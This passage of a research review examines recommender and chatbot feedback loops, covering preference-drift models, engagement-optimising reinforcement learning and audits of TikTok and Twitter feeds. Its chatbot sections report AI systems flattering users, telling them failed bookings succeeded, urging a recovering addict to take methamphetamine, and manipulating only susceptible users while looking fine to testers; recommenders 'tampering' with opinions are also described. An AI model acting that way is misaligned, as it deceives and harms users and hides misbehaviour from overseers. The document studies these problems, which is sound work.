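Here γ is the user's sensitivity, between 0 and 1. The factor α is 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones, which keeps π between 0 and 1. The drift function r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²) has the same sign as the score. It peaks at a score of about 0.7 and then falls toward zero, reflecting the assumption that people with firm opinions are harder to move.

For an item with a score of 0.7 and a user with γ = 0.5, the system predicts a 67% chance of a like, but the true chance is 83%. The system therefore gets more likes than it predicted and adjusts u to raise the score. At the new score, the true chance is again above the prediction, so the system adjusts u again.

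These adjustments can stop only at a fixed point, where every prediction is right. That requires every score to be zero, and if the items vary in every dimension, the only such point is u = 0. The fixed point is unstable. On average, each update adds

Δu = Σ c × s × x

to the user vector, where the sum runs over all items and c is a positive number for each. Because s is the dot product of u and x, the dot product of u with this change is Σ c × s², which is positive. The change therefore always points partly in the direction u already has, and u gets longer at every step unless it starts at exactly zero.

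A score can grow at every step and still grow slowly. With a single item, γ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 1, a score that starts at 0.3 passes 1 after five updates and 2 after about fifty, but reaches only about 3.7 (a 98% chance of a like) after a million. Growth slows because the drift function falls almost to zero. Kalimeris and colleagues leave open how fast u grows when there are many items.

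In the simulations, u grew with every dataset, including 100,000 artificial items over 200 rounds and real film and song ratings over 750 rounds. The predicted chance of a like moved towards 100% for items with positive scores and towards 0% for the rest. The recommender concentrated on the items that best matched the user's starting vector, and did so faster at higher β. Users with higher γ drifted further.

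### How rare content comes to dominate

Kalimeris and colleagues also tested whether scarcity protects people from content they might be drawn to, such as borderline violent videos. They gave a small share of the items, set at five levels from 0.1% to 1%, high values on all 15 features, and started the user with a liking for every feature. At every level, the chance that the recommender would show one of these rare items kept rising as the user kept using the system.

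Softmax makes this possible because it turns differences in score into ratios of probability. If one item is 50 times as likely to appear as another, doubling the user vector makes the first item 2,500 (50²) times as likely. The table applies this to the items in the simulation with β = 1, for a user vector whose 15 entries are all equal.

| Each entry of the user vector | Share of feed if 1% of items are rare | Share of feed if 0.1% are rare |
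|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 98% | 80% |

Cutting the supply tenfold therefore delays the takeover but doesn't prevent it if the vector keeps growing. In the simulations, ordinary items that resembled the rare ones gained first and acted as what Kalimeris and colleagues call a "bridge" to them. On a real platform, these might be videos that nearly break the rules and lead the user to worse ones.

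The simulation began with a user who already liked everything about the rare items. It shows how a recommender could find the few people who like such content and strengthen that preference, but it isn't evidence that an ordinary viewer would develop the same preference.

### Objections to the drift assumption

Both papers assume the drift. Their theorems establish what follows if people respond to content in a certain way, but neither paper measured whether they do. The live trial that Kalimeris and colleagues ran on Facebook tested a remedy, not whether anyone's tastes had changed.

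Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, criticise both models by name because they consider unlimited interest in one kind of content implausible. Jiang and colleagues' theorems partly answer this, since they also cover interest on a bounded scale if degeneracy is defined as approaching the end of the scale. A click probability that approaches 100% would then count as degenerate. But the objection still applies, because a person who clicks on every cookery video and nothing else is also hard to believe in.

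Curmei and colleagues object to the causal link in the Kalimeris model, whose formula makes a person's true taste depend on s, the system's estimate, rather than on what the person has watched. If an engineer erased the user's record by setting u to 0, the formula would instantly give the person a 50% chance of liking everything. The proof that u always grows relies on this link, which keeps the true probability ahead of the prediction however often the system corrects itself.

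Psychology does support some drift. In the mere-exposure effect, people come to like things more just from encountering them. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues describe, people saw pictures of invented products in various proportions, and each exposure to a proportion raised its rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The rise was only 0.03 points when something drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. At 0.2 points per exposure, a rating would climb from the bottom of the scale to the top in 30 exposures, so the effect has to level off.

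Repeated exposure can lower interest as well as raise it. In another experiment, listeners enjoyed a song 15 points less, on a 100-point scale, after a minute than after ten seconds. In a third, liking for a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. Neither runaway model allows for such a drop when someone already likes an item and clicks make them like it more. However, these studies cover only seconds and minutes, so they don't show whether someone tires of cookery videos in general over a year.

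Curmei and colleagues model the mere-exposure effect by moving a person's preference a fixed fraction of the way towards each item shown. With a fraction of 0.1, a preference that starts at 0 reaches 0.65 after ten showings of an item at 1, then keeps approaching 1 without passing it. In Jiang and colleagues' linear model, this corresponds to k = −0.1 and b = 0.1. Repeated exposure can therefore change people's tastes a great deal without runaway growth.

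In Curmei and colleagues' model of conditioning, people move towards content that is better than they expected and away from content that is worse, which makes their interest swing. A greedy recommender repeats an item the user enjoyed, the user's expectations rise to match, and a slight disappointment then starts a collapse into boredom. Eventually another item surprises the user and the cycle begins again. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles, and they haven't fitted any of their models to data from a real recommender. Their work makes unlimited growth look less plausible but doesn't establish what happens instead.

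### Models in which tastes settle

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, keep the reinforcement but fix the length of the taste vector at 1, so that only its direction can change. As in Lin and colleagues' model of users and creators, people move towards what they like and away from what they dislike. If the recommender repeats one item, the angle θ between the person's taste and the item shrinks according to

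tan θ(t) = tan θ(0) / (1 + η)ᵗ

where η is the person's sensitivity. With η = 0.1, someone who starts at 60° has an affinity for the item of 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The affinity rises to 0.83 after ten showings and 0.995 after thirty.

A recommender can therefore earn nearly perfect ratings by repeatedly recommending almost anything the person mildly likes. An observer could not tell from high ratings whether it had found the person's taste or created it. Dean and Morgenstern call the result "mode collapse", because people with slightly different tastes all converge on the nearest available item. Their tastes become much less varied, even though nothing in the model grows without limit.

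They also show that a recommender can keep a person's tastes nearly constant by mixing items on different sides of where those tastes started. In two dimensions, equal numbers of items 30° to the left and right of the starting point would work. This requires a suitable range of items and a good estimate of the starting point, and their proof assumes that people become less impressionable over time.

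*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) also presents a model that keeps tastes bounded. Tastes move towards whatever the recommender shows, so they always end up somewhere among the available items. The recommender uses softmax and learns as it goes, wrongly assuming that tastes are fixed. The paper proves that if β, the strength of the recommender's response, is below a threshold that depends on the items, tastes can settle at only one point. Above the threshold, there may be several such points.

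For two opposite items at +1 and −1, such as videos for and against a policy, the threshold is β = 1. A resting taste y satisfies y = tanh(βy), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Near zero the curve is almost a straight line with slope β, so the loop multiplies a small lean to one side by about β, which is the loop gain. At β = 0.5, the lean dies away. At β = 1.2, it grows until the curve flattens out at 0.66, where the feed gives the favoured side 83% of the slots. At β = 2, it settles at 0.96, with 98% of the slots. Which side wins depends on the user's starting taste and early reactions.

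Lankireddy and colleagues state that all resting points are stable, but in this example the neutral one is unstable whenever β is above 1. The example also shows that a loop with a gain above 1 can still stop, and whether it does harm then depends on where it stops.

One weakness of this model is that the recommender always has the last word. With β = 0, it shows everything equally often and everyone's taste ends up at the same average, whatever they liked before. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, give each person an inherent taste, u₀, that keeps pulling them back. With the settings in their main simulations, each harmless item v that the person chooses changes their taste to

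u(t+1) = 0.15u₀ + 0.5v + 0.35u(t)

If the person chose the same item every time, their taste would settle at a mix of 23% inherent taste and 77% the item. Those weights are also assumptions, and if people responded less strongly to each item, their tastes would stay much closer to where they began.

Users in this model can also turn down the recommendations and choose from everything available elsewhere. Outside sources reduce a platform's influence on its users but don't always make those users safer. The simulated platform never shows harmful content, yet a series of harmless recommendations can shift someone's taste towards harmful content that they then find elsewhere. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their existing preferences. When everyone else accepts what they see,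 an adaptive policy limits the drift in such a user's preferences better than a fixed one.

Even a bounded loop can make people more extreme. In *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018), a simulated user has a fixed prejudice, and personalised recommendations shift their average opinion by an amount that doesn't depend on how strong the prejudice is. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes a 2021 study with a similar model. In that study, opinions became more extreme, and the extreme opinions raised engagement, which sped up the shift.

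### What data would show drift

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe interest directly, and a narrowing click history doesn't prove that a person's interests have drifted. Researchers found in 2014 that the films recommended on the site MovieLens became less varied over time, as did the films users went on to watch and rate. But a feed would also narrow for someone with fixed tastes.

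An experiment could separate drift from this kind of narrowing. A platform would give a randomly chosen group extra cookery videos for several weeks, then show that group and a control group the same random mix of posts. If the first group clicked a larger share of the cookery posts, the feed at that point could not explain the difference, because both groups would be seeing the same posts. The participants should already know cookery well. Otherwise, some might be discovering a taste they had all along, which is how Luo, Yao and Zhang explain the lasting effect of their bedtime campaign.

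This would show whether drift occurs, but not whether it runs away. To test for runaway drift, the platform would have to keep both groups on the same mix and keep measuring. In the linear model, the gap between the groups is multiplied by 1 + k at each step. With k = 0.05 it would double in about 14 steps, and with k = −0.05 it would halve in about the same time. The platform would also need to test both people with strong interests and people with mild ones, because Theorem 2 depends on what happens at the extremes, and boredom may set in only there.

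Restoring the personalised feeds would then measure the whole loop, including the recommender's response. If the gap shrank on the shared mix but widened again under personalisation, the recommender would be supplying the gain that the users' psychology lacked. The platform would still have to test both groups periodically on the same posts, since their ordinary feeds would no longer be comparable. What people read, buy or search for elsewhere would be a further check, because a real change in taste should carry over to places the recommender doesn't control.

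## Systems trained on long-term engagement or approval

A recommender can change people's tastes without planning beyond the next click, as in the models above. Some companies now train recommenders to increase total engagement after a recommendation, including clicks hours later. Such a system can score higher by changing someone's tastes in ways that bring more clicks later. Chatbots that learn from users' approval raise a similar problem within a single conversation.

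### From the next click to a sum of rewards

Most of these recommenders use reinforcement learning, which trains software to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. A recommender's action is the item it shows. The reward is a number that the company calculates from the user's response, such as minutes watched. The state is whatever the system has recorded about the user, which is mostly their history. Training searches for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each state, that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

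R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the next one, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. With γ = 0.9, a click ten items later counts about a third as much as a click now.

Suppose a feed will show someone two posts in a row. They click 50% of cookery posts and 30% of celebrity gossip, but seeing one gossip post raises their click rate for gossip to 80%. Cookery posts have no such effect. A system that maximises the next click shows cookery twice, for an expected total of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 click. A system that maximises the undiscounted sum of clicks shows gossip twice, for an expected total of 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 clicks. It gives up some clicks on the first post because changing the person's taste yields more clicks overall than serving their existing taste.

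With discounting, gossip gets more clicks than cookery when 0.3 + 0.8γ is larger than 0.5 + 0.5γ, which is true when γ is above two thirds. A longer horizon widens the gap. Over ten posts without discounting, gossip gets 7.5 clicks and cookery gets 5.

The software can find this strategy without any concept of taste, by learning from its data that more clicks tend to follow an early gossip post. The formula also makes no distinction between kinds of changes in taste. It would equally describe a recommender that gradually introduces someone to opera they come to love.

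### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

The best-documented early case is a YouTube system that picked candidate videos from a catalogue of millions for a separate model to rank. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how the engineers adapted REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm. For each logged recommendation, the algorithm raises the probability of showing that video to a user in the same state, in proportion to the rewards that followed. The engineers added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so a video's reward could include what someone watched later the same evening.

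The logs came from older recommenders, which had shown some videos far more than others. The engineers corrected for this by giving rarely shown videos more weight, as in the cookery feed earlier, but they had to estimate how likely the old recommenders were to show each video. They also multiplied each weight by the new policy's probability of choosing the video. They simulated the problem with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, where the old system showed the worst item most and the best one least. Without the correction, the new policy would choose the best item 4.5% of the time, as often as the worst. The corrected policy settled on the best item.

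In live tests, the correction nearly tripled the share of nominations that came from outside the videos the old system had favoured. People watched 0.53% more videos, though their total viewing time didn't measurably change. A further adjustment to account for YouTube showing many videos at once raised viewing time by 0.85%.

The old and new versions used the same reward, so these tests can't show the effect of looking hours ahead. The gains came from better use of the logs.

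### Training for return visits

A system trained on a horizon of a few hours doesn't account for whether someone comes back next week. Training directly on return visits is hard because they happen long after the recommendation and have many causes. If one recommendation raised a person's chance of returning from 50% to 50.1%, a randomised experiment would need almost four million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

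Pinterest, where people browse and save images known as Pins, therefore trains on behaviour that appears sooner. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had used the site on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving Pins and following a trail from one related Pin to the next predicted this increase. Light browsing across many topics was also associated with it at first, but the association became negative once the researchers allowed for how much each person had seen.

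The company then trained its models to predict the more promising behaviours and added those predictions to the ranking score. This method has the same aim as reinforcement learning but does not need it. In randomised tests, rewarding deeper sessions on the home feed raised weekly users by 0.1%, and a similar change to notifications raised them by 0.11%.

A Pinterest test also shows why trial length matters. The company began to penalise Pins that people opened and closed within a second. Overall results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that less regular users engaged less and returned less often. The company fixed the problem by lowering the threshold to half a second for those users.

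Pinterest trained another model on whether people returned to Pins. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, in which clicks on revisited Pins rose between 0.95% and 1.42%.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has applied reinforcement learning more directly, in a system that estimates the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. In late 2024, the company gave it to 20% of short-video users. Watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, according to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025). The paper equates a retention gain of this size with millions of additional active users, which seems far too many, since 0.021% of Kuaishou's about 400 million daily users is 84,000.

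Planning within one session can have a larger effect. *RecoMind* (2025) compared a reinforcement learning policy with one that maximised only the next response, in a test covering 40 million users of a video platform. The reinforcement learning policy increased the number of watches by 8.85%. Unlike YouTube's tests, this one compared a longer horizon with a one-step horizon, but it can't show whether watches rose because the sequence of videos was better or because what people wanted to watch changed.

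Some recommenders use reinforcement learning without optimising long-term reward. Kuaishou's OneRec replaces the usual stages of retrieval and ranking with one model that generates recommendations. According to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), it matched the company's whole existing system in a one-week test. But Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* that this kind of reinforcement learning aligns a recommender with another model's scores and doesn't optimise long-term reward. Their own music recommender maximises reward over a session, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. They tested it only on logged data from a streaming service and with a model that simulated listeners' responses.

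### The incentive to change users

A system that predicts clicks can improve by predicting people better or by making them easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between an incentive that exists and one that a training method can act on. Changing users may improve any recommender's performance, but the incentive to do so stays hidden if training never connects a recommendation with its later effects.

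They showed how easily it can emerge, using a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. By cooperating, the program loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A program that learns only from its current score should therefore never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. The researchers then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs that had been cooperating were gaining points from their earlier moves, so they were kept and copied. With large populations, cooperation often took over, even though each program still learned only from its current score.

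The team repeated this with a simulated news site, where each recommendation made readers more interested in its topic and satisfied readers visited more often. Selecting among 20 copies for accuracy produced better predictions sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of readers faster. The simulation guaranteed some drift, so the relevant finding is that selection increased it. In comparisons between equally accurate systems, selection increased drift only once accuracy passed 60%.

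Companies also select among versions. A company might train a model on next clicks but keep whichever version wins a month-long A/B test. This selection is much weaker than in the simulation, because the company compares a few versions once instead of breeding from the winners for hundreds of rounds. Still, the version it keeps may not behave as if only the next click mattered, even though it was trained on next clicks.

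Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply the argument to systems that do plan. In their causal diagram, a recommendation affects a person's opinions, the opinions affect later clicks, and the clicks produce reward. The system can therefore learn to change a person's opinions when doing so would raise the expected reward, which they call "user tampering". They define a system as exploiting tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations couldn't affect opinions.

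To see whether this would happen, they simulated a political feed that made 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. The simulated users became keener on their own side whenever they saw posts from the opposing side. The researchers based this behaviour on studies of social media users, but simplified it heavily. A standard algorithm, Q-learning, trained the recommender to collect as many clicks as possible.

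The recommender first showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist posts to test their reactions. During roughly the second quarter of the session, it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked. It then returned to left-wing posts, and the users clicked more of them than they would have at the start. The recommender tampered with every type of user except centrists.

The arithmetic is the same as in the gossip example. The most left-wing user initially clicked 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, and the simulation capped click rates at 75%. Showing this user 30 left-wing posts at the original click rate would earn 12 clicks. If showing ten right-wing posts first were enough to raise the left-wing click rate to the cap, following them with 20 left-wing posts would earn 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.75 = 16.

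The researchers designed the setup so that the system could polarise users, and chose an algorithm that is certain to find the best strategy eventually. Their result shows that ordinary reward maximisation does not rule out tampering when tampering increases reward. It does not show how often tampering would increase reward with real people.

### Penalising the shifts a system causes

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating the programs through separate copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the game but failed on the simulated news site.

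Another idea is to record a person's preferences once and reward the recommender for the clicks those preferences would predict, so that changing the person's preferences earns it no extra reward. But as Kasirzadeh and Evans point out, someone who becomes interested in politics for their own reasons would keep getting a feed based on their old preferences.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a compromise. Before deploying a recommender, a company would train a model on past behaviour to predict how people's preferences would change under it. It would then compare those changes with a set of "safe" ones, such as the changes that would happen without the system's interference. Finally, it could train the recommender on reward minus a penalty for straying from the safe path:

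score = total reward − λ × distance from the safe preferences

In the gossip example, suppose the safe path leaves the user's click rate for gossip at 30%. The gossip strategy produces 0.1 more clicks but moves that rate by 0.5, so any λ above 0.2 makes cookery the better choice. In Carroll and colleagues' simulations, recommenders with such a penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement.

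Using this on a real platform would be much harder. The model has to predict how people would respond to a recommender nobody has used yet, based on logs from older recommenders. Someone also has to decide which changes in preferences are safe. Dean and Morgenstern take a person's initial preferences as the standard, so a new love of opera would count as a failure. Krueger and colleagues prefer a system with no incentive to influence preferences over one with an incentive to preserve them, so that people remain free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

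Pinterest instead deliberately rewards new interests. Its engineers doubled the training weight of Pins that people engaged with outside their established interests. The share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. Many people would welcome this change, though it is also a way to increase retention.

### Can deployed systems learn this?

There are good reasons to doubt that today's feeds work like the simulated one. YouTube's system counted rewards over hours, and political opinions rarely change that fast. Matveev and colleagues' discount factor gives a like 20 songs later 12% of the value of an immediate one. The simulated recommender could train on the same five types of user for as long as necessary, whereas a platform has to learn from noisy records of people who differ in many ways and who read, talk and sleep between visits.

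Scale partly offsets this, because a platform with hundreds of millions of users can detect tiny average effects of a broad type of content, even if it can never trace one person's return to one video. A strategy that works on many people in the same way is therefore easier to learn than a plan for one particular person.

Optimising for long-term engagement can also protect users. Clickbait attracts clicks but drives some people away later, so optimising for retention tends to discourage it. Pinterest's penalty for Pins that people closed immediately followed this logic. After the company tuned the penalty, people hid and reported fewer Pins.

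None of the deployment papers measured whether people's preferences changed. They report watch time, clicks and retention, which would rise whether a system served people's preferences better or altered them. The lack of evidence for tampering is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The shared-mix experiment in the previous section could help test for it if a platform ran the experiment with two recommenders, one that planned ahead and one that didn't.

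### Chatbots that learn from approval

A chatbot can influence someone without optimizing for long-term results, because it writes a new response for each person and can get their feedback within seconds. Companies usually train chatbots with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a response. If raters prefer agreement to accuracy, training makes the chatbot more agreeable, and its higher ratings make this look like an improvement.

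OpenAI described such a failure in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

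Before release, the update had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy and launched the update based on the evaluation and A/B test results. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April and later called the decision to launch a mistake. It also said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

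The A/B test failed here because, like the new reward, it largely measured approval, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated the thumbs-up signal, so any estimate of how much that signal contributed rests on its engineers' judgement.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the same incentive under controlled conditions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small open model on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy and travel booking. The model learned to tell some users that a booking had succeeded when it hadn't. In one conversation, it encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through a working week.

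The model also learned to manipulate selectively. When only 2% of the simulated users would reward manipulation, it manipulated them and behaved well with everyone else. Suppose manipulation raises a susceptible user's rating by *a* and lowers anyone else's by *b*. Manipulating everybody changes the average rating by 0.02*a* − 0.98*b*, which is a gain only if *a* is more than 49 times *b*. Manipulating only the susceptible users raises the average by 0.02*a*, whatever *b* is. Training on average ratings therefore favours a model that can tell users apart, and a tester who doesn't seem susceptible will see nothing wrong. Filtering out bad responses during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

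The simulated users revealed their susceptibility more clearly than real people might, but real people's ratings show a similar bias. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they rated the chatbot more highly and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its models on either ratings or return visits would therefore reward flattery.

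Evidence from everyday use is consistent with this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by confirming that others were persecuting them. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such harm. The researchers judged this potential from the text and couldn't follow what happened to people afterwards.

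### Companions, goodbyes and heavy use

Companies that offer a chatbot as a friend or partner have a more direct interest in keeping a conversation going. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes across six popular companion apps. More than a third of the apps' replies used tactics such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss or ignoring the goodbye. One app, which focused on wellbeing, never used such tactics.

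The researchers then tested these tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Some of the replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and they often wrote back to object. The more coercive replies also made people more inclined to quit the app, so a company that measured only conversation length would misread the result.

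The study doesn't establish that any company trained its chatbot to do this. A language model could have learned clingy goodbyes from fiction, or a designer could have asked for an affectionate character. One app gave no such replies, which shows that a company can avoid them.

It is hard to tell whether heavy chatbot use makes people dependent. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but participants chose how long to spend, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Loneliness and use could also reinforce each other, with loneliness prompting use and use leaving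 less time for friends.

### Language models inside recommenders

Recommender systems also increasingly use language models. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) counts 4 papers on such systems at leading conferences in 2023, 40 in 2025 and 39 in the first five months of 2026. Some systems use a language model to write a profile of each user or generate extra training data, while others use it to choose the recommendations.

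This adds a new source of error to the learning loop, because the model can make things up and later versions can train on the results. To study this, Park and colleagues simulated five rounds of recommendation and retraining with data on films, books and local businesses. In the main experiment, users accepted every recommendation.

The profiles were often wrong. When GPT-4o inferred the occupations of people in the film data, 93% of its answers didn't match the records, partly because it described many users as film critics, a job that wasn't on the list. When a smaller model made recommendations directly, it named nonexistent items 4% to 13% of the time.

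Retraining neither corrected these errors nor made most of them much worse. The error rate for occupations stayed above 93% throughout, but the bias towards popular items grew over the five rounds. Users also split into two groups in the internal representation of the model that recommended films directly, and the distance between the groups grew from 3.73 to 9.29. The groups had nearly the same tastes in film, so the split didn't reflect what people liked. An older type of recommender showed little or no such separation.

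Park and colleagues suspect that the language model was relying on its own earlier recommendations. For 86% to 92% of users, the item in their history that the model gave the most attention was one the system had recommended. When the researchers replaced half of the accepted recommendations with items people had actually chosen, this fell to between 45% and 65%. A simpler explanation could be that the model just gives most attention to recent items. Its own recommendations would then usually get the most attention when they make up all of the recent history, and would do so about half the time when they make up half of it.

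Mixing real choices with recommended ones improved accuracy. Over the five rounds, the film recommender's success at finding items that people went on to watch fell by up to 6% with recommendations alone, but rose by 24% when half the choices were real.

Generative recommenders such as OneRec may narrow feeds in a different way. Many of them represent each item as a short code and generate that code one piece at a time, as a chatbot writes a sentence word by word. An early piece can stand for a family of similar items, so a small bias there could affect thousands of videos. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) compares these systems with older ones using simulated users and repeated retraining, and tracks concentration among families of codes as well as single items.

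## Experiments on what live feeds amplify

Simulations have to assume how people respond to a feed. Other researchers have studied live platforms instead. Some run automated accounts that act out a fixed interest, which can show how a feed responds to behaviour. Others change what consenting users see, and only these experiments can show how people respond to a feed.

### How fast a feed narrows

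TikTok's For You feed is well suited to automated tests because it depends mostly on what the user did with earlier videos. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran 42 bots on the feed in the summer of 2024. They gave each bot an interest in gaming, food or both, and had it watch about 3,000 videos over roughly a week. A language model used each video's description and hashtags to classify whether the video matched the bot's interest. The bot liked and rewatched matching videos and followed their creators, and it skipped the others after watching 5% to 10% of each.

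Gaming videos became more common for the gaming bots after an average of 66 videos, and food videos became more common for the food bots after an average of 140. The researchers estimate that even 200 videos take only about an hour and a half of browsing. Over the whole run, 67% of the gaming bots' videos were about gaming, and 52% of the food bots' were about food.

After the initial rise, the share of videos matching a bot's interest stayed high, but about a third of the gaming bot's feed was still about other things. The bot got a gaming video 68.4% of the time after seeing another gaming video and 67% of the time after a video about something else, so one more gaming video made almost no difference. The experiment was too short to show whether months of use would narrow the feed further.

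The size of this amplification depends on the comparison. TikTok removed the bots that Baumann and colleagues had created to measure what someone with no particular interest would see, so they compared the food bots with the gaming bots instead. Food made up an average of 2.7% of the feed for five of the gaming bots, and by that measure 52% is a 19-fold increase. But gaming filled more than half of those feeds. Food averaged 6.7% of the remaining slots, which makes the increase about eightfold.

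The same behaviour can also have very different effects on different topics. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts from US addresses for up to 16 days, most of them in September 2025. Half the accounts started by searching for and watching 25 videos on US politics, vaccines, climate change or the flat-earth theory. They then spent up to about an hour a day on the For You feed, where they watched, liked and bookmarked every video that matched their topic and point of view, as well as any cooking video.

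Over 15 days, the eight accounts interested in US politics received 5,117 political videos. The eight flat-earth accounts received 735 videos on their topic, the vaccine accounts 126 and the climate accounts 6. Cooking videos came to dominate the feeds of the last three groups. Vaccine hashtags are about as popular as political ones, so Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses topics prone to misinformation.

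However, selection bias may have made the difference look larger than it was, because an account that came across few vaccine videos gave TikTok much more evidence of an interest in cooking than in vaccines.

Findings like these go out of date quickly. In January 2026, four accounts that watched both left-wing and right-wing videos received mostly left-wing ones, whereas some audits around the 2024 US election had found that TikTok favoured right-wing content. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated older tests after three years and got substantially different results. Watching a video now had more influence than liking it or following its creator, although TikTok may have ignored some of the test accounts' likes and follows.

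Real people send less consistent signals than a bot that likes every matching video. *AutoLike* (2025) cites research on real TikTok users in which 30% to 50% of the videos were personalised. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes a 2024 study of data donated by 347 users, whose feeds quickly became more uniform, especially after likes and follows. Donated data show what people saw, but someone who follows ten cooking accounts may have been getting more interested in cooking anyway. Automated accounts avoid this problem. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) presents a way to clone an account on TikTok's mobile app, so that two accounts with the same history can then behave differently.

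On YouTube, researchers gave bots the viewing histories of real people and had them follow the recommendations. Manoel Ribeiro, one of the researchers, said that people who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do (quoted in Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*). When a bot with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, that history soon stopped affecting its recommendations, according to *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). That paper also reviews research that found people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links on other sites, so the recommender may not be the strongest part of the loop for these viewers.

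### What ranking adds to a feed

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers set out to learn what people wanted to see, which experiments with bots can't measure. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, then asked the person about all of them in random order.

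The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers varied among the chronological tweets. As a rough guide, if anger followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that the average engagement-ranked tweet was angrier than 68% of the chronological ones.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order |
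|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship, political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's opponents, political tweets | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about opponents, political tweets | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

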